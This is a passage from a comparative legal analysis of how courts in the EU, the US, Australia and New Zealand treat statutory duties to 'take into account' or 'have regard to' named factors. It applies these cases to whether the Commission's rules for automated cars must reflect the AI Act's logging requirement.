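| *Friesland Coberco* (2006) | National customs authorities | Whenever they gave reasons | Reasons for their own conclusion |
| *KPN* (2016), on regulators | National telecoms regulators | Only if the recommended model did not suit the circumstances of the case | Reasons for their position, which they also had to send to the Commission |
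| *KPN* (2016), on courts | National courts reviewing the regulators | Only if the facts of the case required it, especially the features of the national market | Reasons based on those facts |

Van Dam describes the regulators' duty as "comply or explain", so it closely resembles the English cogent reasons test. If the same duty applied to the Commission's rules for automated cars, the Commission would normally have to include lifetime logging. It could omit this requirement only by showing that logging did not suit automated cars.

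However, van Dam warns against extending the ruling to other fields without further justification, because two features of telecoms law may explain it. First, the directive used the words "utmost account" and expressly required a regulator that departed from a recommendation to give its reasons. Articles 102 to 109 do neither. Second, the Commission issued the recommendation to stop national regulators from setting call fees in conflicting ways that distorted competition. The Commission's rules for automated cars will be uniform anyway, so that reason does not apply to them.

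In *Friesland Coberco*, the customs regulation contained only an ordinary duty to take the committee's conclusions into account, but the Court still required reasons for departing from them. This partly answers the point about wording, and the case is probably the closest EU precedent for the AI Act's formula. The precedent is limited, though, because the customs officers were deciding one company's application and that company needed to know why it had lost, whereas rules for automated cars apply to everyone.

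The car example also differs from all three cases because the high-risk requirements are legislation. If a regulator must explain why it departs from mere advice, it would be odd if the Commission did not have to explain why it departs from requirements that legislators adopted. The Commission's lawyers could reply that legislators chose not to bind carmakers, so for cars the requirements have only the force that the clause gives them. That is a good argument for letting the Commission depart from Article 12, but a weaker one for letting it do so without giving reasons.

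Following the requirements would not make the Commission's rules safe from challenge either. In *KPN*, the Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, thought that following the recommendation implied that the fee caps were proportionate, according to EU Law Analysis' *The building of a Digital Single Market* (2016). The Court held that national judges could still decide for themselves whether the caps were proportionate. Similarly, if the Commission did require lifetime logs, a carmaker might argue that they were needlessly expensive, and the Commission could not settle the matter by citing Article 12.

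### The manifest error test

Where the law gives an institution wide discretion, EU judges look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers (using a power for a purpose other than the stated one) or a clear breach of the limits of the discretion. They do not normally ask whether an institution made the best choice. Proportionality requires that a measure not go beyond what is appropriate and necessary to reach its aim, but where discretion is wide, judges annul a measure on this ground only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". If a measure depends on a forecast, they judge the forecast by the information available when the institution made it.

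The Court developed much of this approach in cases on farm policy, where the treaties give EU legislators political responsibility. The Commission has no such role when it writes technical rules under the vehicle safety regulation. But the Court also gives the Commission latitude in complex technical evaluations, and deciding what an AI braking system should record would very likely count as one. A challenger would therefore struggle to win by calling an expert who thinks lifetime logs are worth the money.

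### The Munich microscope

The EU courts review how an authority made a decision more strictly than the decision itself. Between 1979 and 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty if no manufacturer in what is now the EU made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office initially let the microscope in free of duty but later demanded 31,110 German marks, plus import tax. In 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so the university had to pay.

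In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a German court asked the Court of Justice whether a Commission decision was valid, and doubted that the Court should keep limiting its review to manifest errors in such technical cases. The Court accepted that the Commission needed room for technical judgement, but said this made procedural guarantees "of even more fundamental importance". The Commission had to examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects" of the case, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

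The Commission failed on each point. It relied entirely on a group of experts and admitted that it always followed their opinion, because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology or geography, or had asked anyone who did. The university, which knew best what it needed the microscope for, had no chance to comment. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court declared the decision invalid without saying whether the Philips microscope was as good.

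The right to a hearing is harder to apply to rules for cars, because the ruling concerned one importer and makers of general rules do not have to hear every affected person. The duty of careful examination is easier to apply. If the Commission decided what automated cars should record by relying on crash investigation specialists, none of whom understood how machine-learning systems fail, a challenger could argue that it had repeated its mistake in the microscope case.

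### Cotton and the missing labour costs

In *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), the Court of Justice applied a similar idea to general rules. In a 2004 reform of farm subsidies, the Council kept 35 percent of the old cotton aid for farmers who grew cotton and moved the other 65 percent into a payment that farmers received whatever they grew. It wanted cotton to remain profitable enough that farmers would not switch to other crops. Spain argued that 35 percent was too little.

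The Council relied on a Commission table that estimated a Spanish cotton farmer's income and costs per hectare. The farmer would receive €750 from selling cotton and €1,039 in aid, or €1,789 in total. After costs of €1,045, €744 would be left. That was more than the €334 for durum wheat, though less than the €914 for maize, so cotton seemed viable.

Spain put the costs at €1,861.81 or more, because it included labour. The farmer would then lose about €73 a hectare, using the Commission's own income figure. When the judges asked at the hearing, the Commission confirmed that it had left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families. It said that the regional figures were unreliable and that such costs were hard to divide among a farm's crops.

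The judges did not decide whose figures were right, but they said the relevance of labour costs was "scarcely deniable", and that difficulty in obtaining the information did not make it less relevant. Nor had anyone examined the effect on ginning plants, which separate the fibre from the seed. Cotton is worth little before ginning and farmers cannot send it far, so they need a plant nearby.

The Court requires the institutions to be able to show that they "actually exercised their discretion" when they adopted the act, which means having considered all the relevant factors and circumstances. At the very least, they must produce the basic facts on which their choice depended. The Council could not do this, so the Court annulled the cotton scheme. Because farmers might already have adapted to the scheme, the Court let it operate until the Council adopted a new one, which the Council had to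 do within a reasonable time.

Spain had therefore shown that the Council's work was inadequate, which is different from showing that the scheme did harm. Three ginning firms later sued for €4.45 million in compensation and lost because they lacked evidence that the scheme had damaged their businesses, according to *Cotton ginning firms' bid for EUR 4.45m compensation dismissed* (Gasteen, 2010).

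The Council was acting as a legislator in this case, with political discretion over farm policy. The Commission has narrower powers when it writes rules for cars, so the judges would probably expect at least as much of it.

### Full regard for sheep and goats

Ms Jippes kept four sheep and two goats as a hobby in the Dutch village of Yde. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 she wanted to vaccinate them, but EU law had banned preventive vaccination since the early 1990s. The authorities instead slaughtered animals on infected farms and sometimes on farms nearby. The Commission had allowed emergency vaccination in part of the Netherlands, but Yde was outside that area.

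A protocol to the EC Treaty obliged the Community and its member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" in farm policy. Jippes and two local animal protection societies argued that the ban broke a general principle of law against exposing animals to unnecessary suffering. *Animal Welfare Before the Court of Justice* (Vomacka, 2020) describes the case as the Court's first chance to explain the place of animal welfare in EU law.

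In *Jippes and Others* (2001), the Court of Justice ruled against Jippes and found that no such general principle existed. The official summary of the judgment nevertheless records an obligation to take account of animal welfare when making and implementing policy (Court of Justice (2001)). The Court also found the vaccination ban proportionate because the costs and drawbacks of vaccinating every animal "would greatly outweigh those of a non-vaccination policy", according to the trade publication Just Food. Vaccination would also have hurt exports.

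The judges regretted that Jippes could not vaccinate her animals during the outbreak, but would not let one person's situation call into question a policy that protected all livestock. According to Agence Europe's *European policy to combat foot and mouth disease*, they also noted that the ban allowed emergency vaccination in some cases, such as for rare species in zoos.

"Full regard" sounds stronger than "taken into account", but it still did not get Jippes the desired result. The case differs from the cotton case partly in the work done before the decision. Before the Council banned vaccination in 1990, the Commission had studied the two policies and concluded that not vaccinating was better for the Community as a whole. There was also a study in the cotton case, but it omitted something that could have reversed its conclusion.

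The two duties also differ in precision. "Welfare requirements of animals" is broad, and slaughtering infected herds quickly can spare other animals from disease, so an institution can claim that either policy serves animal welfare. Article 12 is much more specific, so the Commission could not plausibly describe a rule without lifetime recording as another way of logging.

### What the rules themselves must explain

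Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The reasons must show clearly how the institution reached its conclusion, so that the people concerned can understand it and a court can review it. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, has said that the detail required depends on the circumstances, including the content of the measure and affected people's interest in an explanation.

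The standard for giving reasons is low for general rules. Spain complained that the cotton regulation never explained why the aid no longer depended on a harvest. The Court of Justice rejected this complaint, although it annulled the scheme in the same judgment. The preamble set out the general situation that led to the reform and its general aims, and the judges thought it would be "excessive" to demand specific reasons for each technical choice.

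So Spain lost its argument about the regulation's text but won on what the institutions had examined. A preamble can be brief if the institution can later show the judges the work behind it, but a well-written preamble cannot make up for a factor that nobody studied.

### If the Commission never examined logging

The Commission might end up with rules that fall short of Article 12 in at least three ways. Of these, annulment is most likely if it never examined record-keeping at all. For example, officials might have copied the crash recorder requirement from the rules for ordinary cars, with no study, draft or committee paper that mentions recording missed pedestrians or false alarms.

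This would breach the clause on even the loosest reading of "taken into account", so the judges would not have to decide how strong the duty is. Nor would they have to work out for themselves what is relevant, as they did with labour costs in the cotton case, because legislators have already told the Commission to consider Article 12. A challenger could also rely directly on the clause, without having to show, as Spain did, that the measure was disproportionate.

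The Commission might add a sentence to the preamble stating that it had taken the AI Act's requirements into account. That might meet the duty to state reasons, because Article 296 requires little explanation for general rules. But it would not satisfy a judge who asked to see the basic facts, because the Commission would have none to produce.

A more promising defence is that the decision to keep the crash recorder was itself a decision about record-keeping. Whether this defence succeeds would depend on the officials' documents. If officials had compared the recorder with Article 12's requirements, even briefly, they could show that they had exercised their discretion. If they had carried over an old requirement without making that comparison, keeping the recorder would be evidence only of what they had decided about crashes.

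The Commission could also order a study after being sued. In the English case on the energy efficiency of new homes, a later assessment persuaded the court to leave the policy in place. But the EU formula refers to what the institutions did "in adopting the act", which suggests that a later study could not make the rules lawful. The Commission could still rely on the study to adopt new rules, which might require no more logging than the old ones.

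### If it rejected logging for technical reasons

The Commission's position would be strongest if it had studied lifetime logging and rejected it. Suppose its engineers found that, of 200 known faults in pedestrian detectors, crash recorders would help reveal 150 and lifetime logs 160. The Commission might then conclude that the extra ten did not justify keeping years of records of what happens on public streets, especially if manufacturers had to retest the detectors every year anyway.

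The Commission's conclusion would not be a manifest error merely because another expert might give the ten faults more weight. *Jippes* suggests that judges would accept a policy with real disadvantages for some people if the institution had compared it with the alternative and left room for exceptions.

A challenger would look for a flaw in the study instead. If the engineers took their 200 faults only from cars that had crashed, they would have left out the near misses that lifetime logs are supposed to capture. The study would resemble the cotton table, which left out the labour costs that might have made cotton unprofitable. The Commission could not excuse the gap by saying that near misses are hard to count, since the judges rejected that kind of excuse for labour costs. It might have to ask manufacturers for test data or run a trial.

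The challenger could also argue that the clause imposes a duty of result, so that even a good study would not make the rules lawful. The cases on non-binding texts give this argument little support, because even a duty to take "utmost account" of a recommendation left regulators free to depart from it in suitable circumstances.

If the Court followed the approach in *KPN*, it would probably examine the type of reason as well as the quality of the study. The limited value of the extra records, the filming of streets and the annual retest are reasons specific to automated cars, so they should pass. The cost of data storage might not be enough on its own, since makers of heart monitors will have to pay for that too.

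### If it required less and explained nothing

The outcome would be hardest to predict if the Commission adopted a weaker version of Article 12 without explanation. For example, it might require automated cars to record every time the AI brakes and to keep the record for 30 days, but not to record pedestrians the system missed. The preamble would mention the AI Act in general terms and give no reason for the 30-day period or for leaving out missed pedestrians.

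The Commission would be in a stronger position than if it had ignored logging altogether, because the rule itself suggests that somebody thought about the subject. It could also argue that the 30 days and the choice of events are technical details, and that the Court does not require specific reasons for those. If its internal papers contained a proper comparison of several kinds of log, the rule would probably survive.

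If the papers, like the preamble, did not mention the near misses, the rule would be nearly as vulnerable as one that ignored logging. The judges would know what the Commission chose but not whether it had considered the near misses. The text of a weaker rule looks the same whether it resulted from careful weighing, a late compromise with national representatives or a drafter's oversight.

A challenger would have a second argument even if the papers were good. In *Friesland Coberco* and *KPN*, an authority that departed from a text it had to take into account had to explain why. Leaving out missed pedestrians departs from a standard that legislators named, so it is arguably more than the kind of technical choice that Spain complained about. On this argument, the Commission would have to state its reason publicly, and giving it for the first time in court would not be enough.

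The argument is reasonable, but it would require the Court to extend a duty from national authorities to the Commission, and from decisions in particular cases to general rules. The Court would also have to find that duty in a clause that does not mention reasons. The Commission could easily avoid the risk by adding a paragraph to the preamble explaining why 30 days is enough and why the car need not record the people it failed to detect. The second point might be harder to explain, because engineers would most want to know about the pedestrians the car missed.

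## How closely do American and Australian courts check that something was considered?

The Commission would be most likely to lose in the EU courts if it had never examined record-keeping for automated cars. American courts strike down rules for the same kind of omission, and two of the best-known cases involve road vehicles. The courts apply the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Australian judges ask whether a statute required the decision-maker to consider a particular matter and, if so, whether they did.

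### The airbags nobody discussed

In 1977 the US government required carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, which close around the occupant by themselves. The road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach permanently. NHTSA decided that the benefits no longer justified a cost of about $1 billion and rescinded the requirement before it took effect.

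In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983), all nine justices of the Supreme Court of the United States faulted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) because it did not mention the option of requiring airbags when it explained its decision. Airbags were the obvious answer if people were going to detach automatic seatbelts, and NHTSA still considered them effective.

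The Court said that a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to its expertise. Pierce (2026) still describes applying this test as the duty of a reviewing court.

The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons for rejecting airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The justices refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself. Under this rule, the Commission's lawyers could not defend the missing logs with a privacy argument that no official had made when the Commission adopted the rules. The American rule is stricter than the approach in the English case on energy-efficient homes, where a later assessment saved the policy.

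An agency does not have to discuss every imaginable alternative. Airbags were different because they were one of the two technologies in the existing standard. Lifetime logging would be at least as hard as airbags to dismiss as a remote idea, since EU legislators put it on the list of things to consider.

The Court also said that an agency must explain itself more fully when it rescinds a rule than it may have to when it never acts. An American agency that put off writing rules for automated cars would therefore probably face lighter review than one that wrote rules and then removed the requirement to keep logs.

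### Truck drivers' health

Congress required working-hours rules for truck drivers to "ensure" that driving does not harm their physical condition. In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration raised the maximum daily driving time from 10 to 11 hours and the minimum rest between shifts from 8 to 10. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases about agency rules.

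In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), the agency argued that it had considered drivers' health throughout, because tired drivers cause crashes. The D.C. Circuit replied that preventing crashes was a different subject from protecting drivers' health, since a driver could avoid every crash and still develop back problems or a weakened immune system. The agency was free to conclude that such effects were minor or that cost outweighed them, but it had to say so in the rule and explain why. Because it had said nothing about them, the court annulled the whole rule, including the longer rest periods for drivers.

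The judges held that a factor that a statute makes mandatory is "by definition" an important aspect of the problem, so a challenger doesn't have to persuade the court that it matters. In this case Congress had told the agency to "ensure" something, which is stronger than a duty to consider. But the judges required the agency only to consider the factor, and accepted that cost might outweigh it.

This reasoning would weaken the Commission's defence that keeping the crash recorder was itself a decision about record-keeping, if the Commission had never compared crash recorders with Article 12. Crash recorders and lifetime logs overlap, as crashes and drivers' health do, but an American judge would want evidence that the Commission had considered near misses separately.

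The same judgment discusses recording devices. In 1995 Congress ordered a rulemaking "dealing with" several fatigue issues, including "automated and tamper-proof recording devices". The agency first proposed to replace paper logbooks, which drivers often falsified, with electronic recorders. It then dropped the proposal, saying that the costs and benefits were unknown, that different makers' devices would be incompatible, and that drivers saw the recorders as an assault on their privacy.

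The judges thought this explanation was "probably flawed". Congress had obliged the agency to evaluate recorders seriously, though not to require them. The agency had neither tested the few devices on the market nor estimated their benefits, so the judges called its lack of knowledge "willful". Privacy and incompatibility might have been good objections, but nobody could tell whether they outweighed the benefits without studying those benefits.

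The omission of drivers' health was enough to decide the case without these remarks. But they are the closest American parallel to the missing logs, because legislators named a recording device and the rule-maker left it out, citing cost and privacy. They suggest that the Commission would have a much stronger privacy argument if it had first estimated how many faults the logs would reveal.

After Public Citizen won, the agency adopted the 11-hour limit again instead of restoring the ten-hour one. The D.C. Circuit (2007) ruled against the agency a second time because the public had no chance to comment on the method behind its crash-risk model. According to a brief by Public Citizen (2012), several of the challengers then brought a third case, dropped it when the agency amended the rule, and challenged the amended rule. The D.C. Circuit (2013) left the 11-hour limit in place.

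### Factors to compare and factors to take into account

Much earlier, the D.C. Circuit had reviewed a decision by an agency that did consider the factors on its list. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the pollution that nearly 300 paper mills could discharge into water. The statute divided the factors the EPA had to consider into two groups, and the D.C. Circuit treated the two groups differently in *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Costle* (1978).

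| | Comparison factors | Consideration factors |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Consider cost "in relation to" the reduction in pollution | "Take into account" |
| Factors | Cost and pollution reduction only | Age of equipment, manufacturing process, engineering, energy use, other environmental effects, and anything else EPA thought appropriate |
| EPA's task | Balance one against the other, though not with precision | Find out how large each factor is, and reach an express conclusion about its bearing |
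| Choice of weight | Limited by Congress | Left to EPA |

The mills pointed out that cleaning waste water uses energy and produces sludge that needs disposal. They wanted EPA to subtract these harms from the benefits of cleaner water. EPA had estimated that the limits would raise the industry's energy use by about 2.4 percent, and that of the most polluting mills by 18 percent. It had also estimated the amount of sludge. The judges said this was enough, because EPA only had to give "some attention" to each consideration factor and could relate the factors to one another as it saw fit.

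The consideration factors are introduced by the same verb that the AI Act's formula uses, and the court's reading is close to the loosest of the three readings of "taken into account". But the court also required EPA to reach its own express conclusion, so an agency that studied the logs without stating what it concluded from them might not have complied.

Two of the court's reasons fit the AI Act poorly. The first was that EPA could add factors to the list, so judges could not assign fixed weights to those already on it, but Articles 8 to 15 are a closed list. The second was that Congress trusted EPA to care about sludge and air pollution without supervision, because protecting the environment was its whole mission. When the Commission regulates cars, it has concerns other than AI safety, including the interests of European industry.

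### A railway and its environmental report

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, or NEPA, is probably the best-known American duty to consider something. It requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects before approving it. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The Board's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages with appendices, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The D.C. Circuit annulled the approval partly for this reason.

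The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, said that judges had let a modest procedural requirement become a tool for blocking projects. He said they should defer to an agency's choices about how widely and deeply to investigate, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that even a flawed statement need not undo the approval, unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project if the statement had been better.

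Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. NAEP, an American association of environmental professionals, counted 13 published cases after the ruling and found that agencies won 92 percent of them. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reported that only three courts had annulled an agency's action since the ruling.

It is less clear how far the ruling reaches beyond environmental statements. Kavanaugh relied heavily on NEPA being "purely procedural". He contrasted NEPA, which only requires an agency to write an adequate report, with laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limit what an agency may decide. The trucking statute is of the second kind. The AI Act's formula is somewhere in between, because it doesn't prescribe a result, but the requirements it refers to could be written into the rules and are not just side effects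 of them.

The Board also had no authority over oil wells or refineries. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues would have decided the case on that ground alone, because an agency gains little from studying a harm it cannot lawfully prevent. She noted that an agency with more power to prevent harm has a greater duty to consider it. The Commission plainly has the power to require logs in automated cars, so it could not use her reasoning to justify ignoring them.

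The Court also did not say that an agency may skip something Congress named. The Board had written the statement, and the dispute was about how far it had to look beyond the railway itself. Kavanaugh cited *State Farm* for the ordinary test of whether a decision is reasonable and reasonably explained.

Judges also still decide what a statute means. Bolinder (2026) argues that they must settle whether an agency had legal authority before they ask whether it acted arbitrarily. Similarly, under *Seven County*, the court decides what the word "detailed" means, but the agency mostly decides which details a particular report needs. On that approach, an American judge would decide what "taken into account" requires, but would leave the agency much freedom to decide how long and thorough its study should be.

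Courts have already applied the ruling to documents other than full environmental statements, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *NHPA Caselaw Needs a "Course Correction"* (2025), wants courts to show similar restraint under the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires agencies to consider historic buildings and sites. Both the extension and the proposal stay close to NEPA, because they concern information that agencies must consider before they approve or fund projects.

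Kavanaugh's advice about the depth of an investigation is the part most likely to spread, because every agency that studies something has to decide when to stop. That advice makes the D.C. Circuit's remarks on electronic recorders look more vulnerable than its ruling on drivers' health. A judge today might hesitate to tell an agency that it should have tested more devices, but that hesitation would not help an agency that had never considered a mandatory factor.

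### What "have regard to" means in Australia

One Australian judgment gives the phrase "have regard to" an unusually strong meaning. In *Sean Investments* (1979), an official setting nursing home fees had to have regard to the costs of providing the care. Justice Mason of the High Court, Australia's highest court, said the official had to give weight to those costs as "a fundamental element" in the decision. If a European court read "taken into account" in the same way, the Commission could not meet its duty merely by mentioning Article 12 on the last page of a study.

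However, the statute in that case singled out costs, so it was natural to treat them as central. It is harder to treat every item on a long list as fundamental, and Australian judges have been reluctant to apply Mason's phrase automatically to other statutes. The list of seven specific AI requirements is short enough to make the argument possible, but the requirements range widely, from data quality to cybersecurity.

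Mason gave a more general account in *Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A minister had to decide whether to grant land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had told earlier ministers that the official report understated what it stood to lose, but the department left this out of the new minister's briefing. The High Court held that the minister was bound to consider the company's information, even though he personally knew nothing about it. Poor briefing was no excuse, as in the English case on the Independent Living Fund.

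But Mason set limits. An omission matters only if the statute requires the decision-maker, expressly or by implication, to consider the point. A court may disregard an omission too trivial to have affected the decision. The decision-maker generally decides how much weight to give each factor, although a court can intervene if they give a very important factor so little weight that the decision is manifestly unreasonable.

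Later judges looked more closely at what happens in the decision-maker's mind. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court reviewed a ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, which the minister, Robert Tickner, had imposed to protect Aboriginal heritage. He had to consider the representations people had sent in, but he had not read them all himself. The court said that considering a representation takes an "active intellectual process" directed at it, and held that the ban was invalid.

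Courts can use this test to catch a minister who signs without reading. But a judge who finds the reasoning weak may be tempted to say that the mental process was not active enough. The court would then be reviewing the merits of the decision while claiming to review only the process.

### A claim left for later

The High Court of Australia warned against this in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). The plaintiff, a South Sudanese citizen, arrived in Australia in 2006 on a humanitarian visa. He received a 12-month prison sentence for two assaults in 2017, and the government cancelled his visa. He asked it to reverse the cancellation because he feared persecution, torture and death if he had to return, as Dunlop, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs [2022] HCA 17*, recounts.

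A ministerial direction required officials to take certain matters into account in such cases. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *High Court*, these included Australia's "international non-refoulement obligations", its treaty duties not to return people to certain kinds of serious harm. The official handling the request did not decide whether Australia owed the man those duties, because the man could make the same claim by applying for a protection visa.

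A majority of the High Court accepted this. An official must read, understand and evaluate what the person has written, but the official decides how much weight it deserves. The majority warned that judges could treat phrases such as "active intellectual process" as permission to examine the merits. Justice Edelman dissented in a judgment he titled "A sentence of death" (Honnery 2022, *Justice deferred*).

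### When is little weight really an omission?

Courts in both countries often set aside a decision if the official completely failed to consider a factor named in the statute, but they usually uphold a reasoned decision to give that factor little weight. *M1* does not fit this pattern neatly, because the official put off the central question and still won. However, he had read the man's claims, officials could examine them properly in another procedure, and the direction that named the treaty duties was not part of the statute.

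The Commission might similarly say that it would deal with logging in a later act, but the comparison would be weak unless that act were a real prospect. The man could apply for a protection visa himself, whereas nobody hit by an automated car can make the Commission start work on new rules, and the clause for automated vehicles sets no deadline.

An earlier Australian ruling shows that a decision-maker can also consider something too late. In *Acting Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs v CWY20*, an acting minister had referred to the same treaty duties when exercising his general discretion over a visa. The parties disputed whether he also had to consider them earlier, when deciding what was in the national interest. The Full Federal Court dismissed the government's appeal.

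An agency can also lose after considering something and giving reasons, as happened in the second half of *State Farm*. NHTSA had discussed detachable automatic seatbelts and explained why it expected them to do little good. Five justices found the explanation inadequate because it ignored people's inertia. People have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. The other four thought the explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough.

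In the same document, the majority saw a factor that NHTSA had overlooked, while the minority saw a judgement about uncertain evidence. Much therefore depends on how narrowly a court defines what the decision-maker had to consider. If the Commission's study of record-keeping covered only cars that had crashed, its lawyers would argue that it had given Article 12 little weight, and a challenger would argue that it had never considered near misses. The wording of Article 12 favours the challenger, because it refers to situations that present a risk, and these need not end in a crash.

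## Does it matter which verb the legislature chose?

Most of the judgments so far interpret one phrase in one statute, so it is hard to tell how much the result depended on the wording. Laws that use weaker and stronger verbs side by side, or in which the legislature replaced one verb with another, are better evidence. Courts and tribunals have dealt with both kinds of law in disputes over sea pollution, hormone-treated beef, seabed mining and a house extension in the New Forest. They generally treat the verb as important, but decision-makers have sometimes lost under a weak verb and won under a strong one.

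### Pollution from land and pollution from ships

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to pass laws against marine pollution. It refers them to international rules for each source of pollution, but the wording differs from source to source.

| Source of pollution | Article | How national law must relate to the international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Land, such as factories and rivers | 207 | States adopt laws "taking into account" the rules |
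| Seabed activities, such as offshore drilling | 208 | National law must be no less effective than the rules |
| Dumping of waste at sea | 210 | National law must be no less effective than the rules |
| Ships flying the state's flag | 211 | National law must "at least have the same effect" as the rules |
| The atmosphere | 212 | States adopt laws "taking into account" the rules |

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained the difference in an advisory opinion on climate change (ITLOS, 2024). Article 207 requires states to take international rules into account. They do not have to adopt the rules in their own law, but they must "in good faith, give due consideration to them". The tribunal expressly contrasted this duty with Article 211, which sets a "minimum threshold" that national law must meet and may exceed.

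The opinion is not binding and concerns states, but it is a close parallel to the EU's formula for AI because the phrase is almost the same and applies to bodies that write general rules. The tribunal also compared that phrase with stronger wording in the same treaty, as a court could compare the clause for automated cars with the one for machinery. On the tribunal's reading, the Commission could leave lifetime logs out of its rules for automated cars after considering Article 12 in good faith. A study officials ordered only to justify a decision they had already made would presumably not count as good-faith consideration. But the tribunal did not say that states must explain why they depart from the rules.

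States cannot use the soft wording of Article 207 to justify doing little about pollution from land, because other articles also apply. Article 194 requires states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. ITLOS called this a duty of conduct, which a state can fulfil even if pollution continues, but said the standard for greenhouse gases is "stringent" and not left largely to the state's discretion. States must also implement any international rules that bind them. A government that considered a binding climate treaty and then ignored it might comply with Article 207 but still breach the convention.

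The AI Act has no such backup for automated cars, so someone who wanted the logs would have to rely mainly on the soft clause.

The tribunal had to take outside rules into account in its own reasoning, and Rioseco (2025) considers its extensive use of them the most decisive choice of method in the opinion. It relied on the Paris Agreement's temperature goal and timeline for reducing emissions. A critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog objects that the tribunal did not explain why it chose those two standards and did not draw on others in the agreement, such as "highest possible ambition". The Commission would be open to the same criticism if it carried over two of the seven specific AI requirements without mentioning the rest.

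### "Based on" and "conform to" in the beef dispute

The European Community banned meat from animals treated with growth hormones, and in 1996 the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety requires members to base their measures on international standards where they exist. Under a separate paragraph, measures that "conform to" the standards are presumed lawful. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, had adopted standards for most of the hormones in dispute.

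The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) distinguished between a measure "based on" a standard and one that "conforms to" it. A measure can be based on a standard if it adopts only some of the standard's elements, but it conforms to the standard only if it includes them all. The decision rejected the reading of the panel that first heard the case. The panel had treated the two expressions as equivalent, which made the Codex standards mandatory, according to a summary from the University of Reading.

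"Based on" is stronger than "taken into account", because a body can consider a standard and still adopt none of it. If the EU's formula had used "based on", the Commission could have required automated cars to log every time the AI brakes, without requiring them to log pedestrians the system missed. That rule would include part of Article 12. But the Commission could not have just kept an old crash recorder requirement that was not derived from the article.

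The Appellate Body also would not lightly assume that sovereign states had accepted the heavier of two possible duties, since the heavier one would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law. That reason does not apply to the Commission, which is not a sovereign state agreeing to limit its own powers. It gets its power to write the rules for automated cars from the same legislators who told it to take the AI requirements into account.

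Although Europe won the argument about wording, it lost the case because a different article required it to base the ban on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that it had not done so.

### The New Zealand scale

New Zealand has perhaps used more of these verbs than any other country. In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, whose English and Māori texts differ. About 40 statutes now refer to the Treaty's "principles", which include partnership between the Crown and Māori and active protection of Māori interests. Depending on the statute, public bodies must "have regard to", "take into account", "give effect to", "uphold" or "honour" the Treaty or its principles.

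According to Crown Law's *Additional Documents of the Crown* (2026), a bundle that the government's lawyers filed in an inquiry, officials consider "give effect to" stronger than "have regard to" or "take into account". Four advisers to ministers reached a similar view, and knew of no authoritative distinction between the two weaker expressions. They could not rank some other verbs, such as "acknowledge". The governing councils of some educational institutions have a duty to "acknowledge" the principles, and the advisers wrote that they did not know what the word meant there.

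*Environmental Defence Society v New Zealand King Salmon* (2014) is the leading case on strongly worded duties, although it did not concern the Treaty. A company wanted to farm salmon in Port Gore, a bay in the Marlborough Sounds. The regional plan had to "give effect to" a national coastal policy, which said that plans must avoid adverse effects on areas of outstanding natural character. A board of inquiry accepted that the farm would harm such an area, but weighed the harm against the economic benefits and changed the plan to allow the farm.

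New Zealand's Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that "give effect to" means "implement", so the board could not let other considerations outweigh a clear national policy. The board had considered the policy carefully, which might well have been enough under a duty to take it into account.

The court added that the force of the duty depends on what the body must give effect to. A body has little choice when a policy is specific and unqualified, but it has several ways of implementing a general aim.

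### A weak verb that stopped a mine

In *Trans-Tasman Resources* (2021) the same court dealt with a weaker verb. A company wanted to mine iron sand from the seabed off Taranaki and return most of the material to the sea. The committee deciding its application had to "take into account" the effects on existing interests. Under a separate clause, this duty was one of the ways the statute recognised the Crown's responsibility to give effect to the Treaty principles.

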